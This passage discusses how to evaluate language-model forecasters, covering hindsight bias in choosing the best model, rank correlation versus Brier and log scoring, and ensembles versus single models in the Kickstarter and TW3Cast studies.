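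Choosing the best model in hindsight probably explains much of the venture result. With 30 projects, a rank correlation of about 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.11. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and the four best versions of GPT-5 were equally good, and their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the one that came first would look about 0.06 better than it really was, on average. The actual gap between Gemini and the three-model ensemble was 0.05.

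A second round of the tournament, in which Csaszar and colleagues tested the language models on 26 other projects, supports this reading. The correlation between the models' performance rankings in the two rounds was 0.54. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 versions were again among the best, so the first round was informative, but 30 projects are too few to identify the single best model reliably.

The choice of score also affects the comparison. The three-model ensemble had a lower rank correlation than each of its members, but it could not have had a higher squared error than every member. Rank correlation ignores how confident a forecast is. The Brier and log scores penalise overconfidence, so averaging can improve them by making extreme probabilities more moderate, even if the ranking of the events stays the same. This benefit could not appear in the Kickstarter results, which were scored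 by rank correlation.

These explanations are hard to separate because no two studies differ in only one respect. A cleaner test would choose the single model and the combination on one set of outcomes and compare them on another. TW3Cast comes close, because Thierry and Rochet made all their choices on training data, but they identified the best single model from the leaderboard itself. TW3Cast's tournament used several strong models and still did worse overall than using one of them for every task, which is a reason to be cautious about automatic selection.
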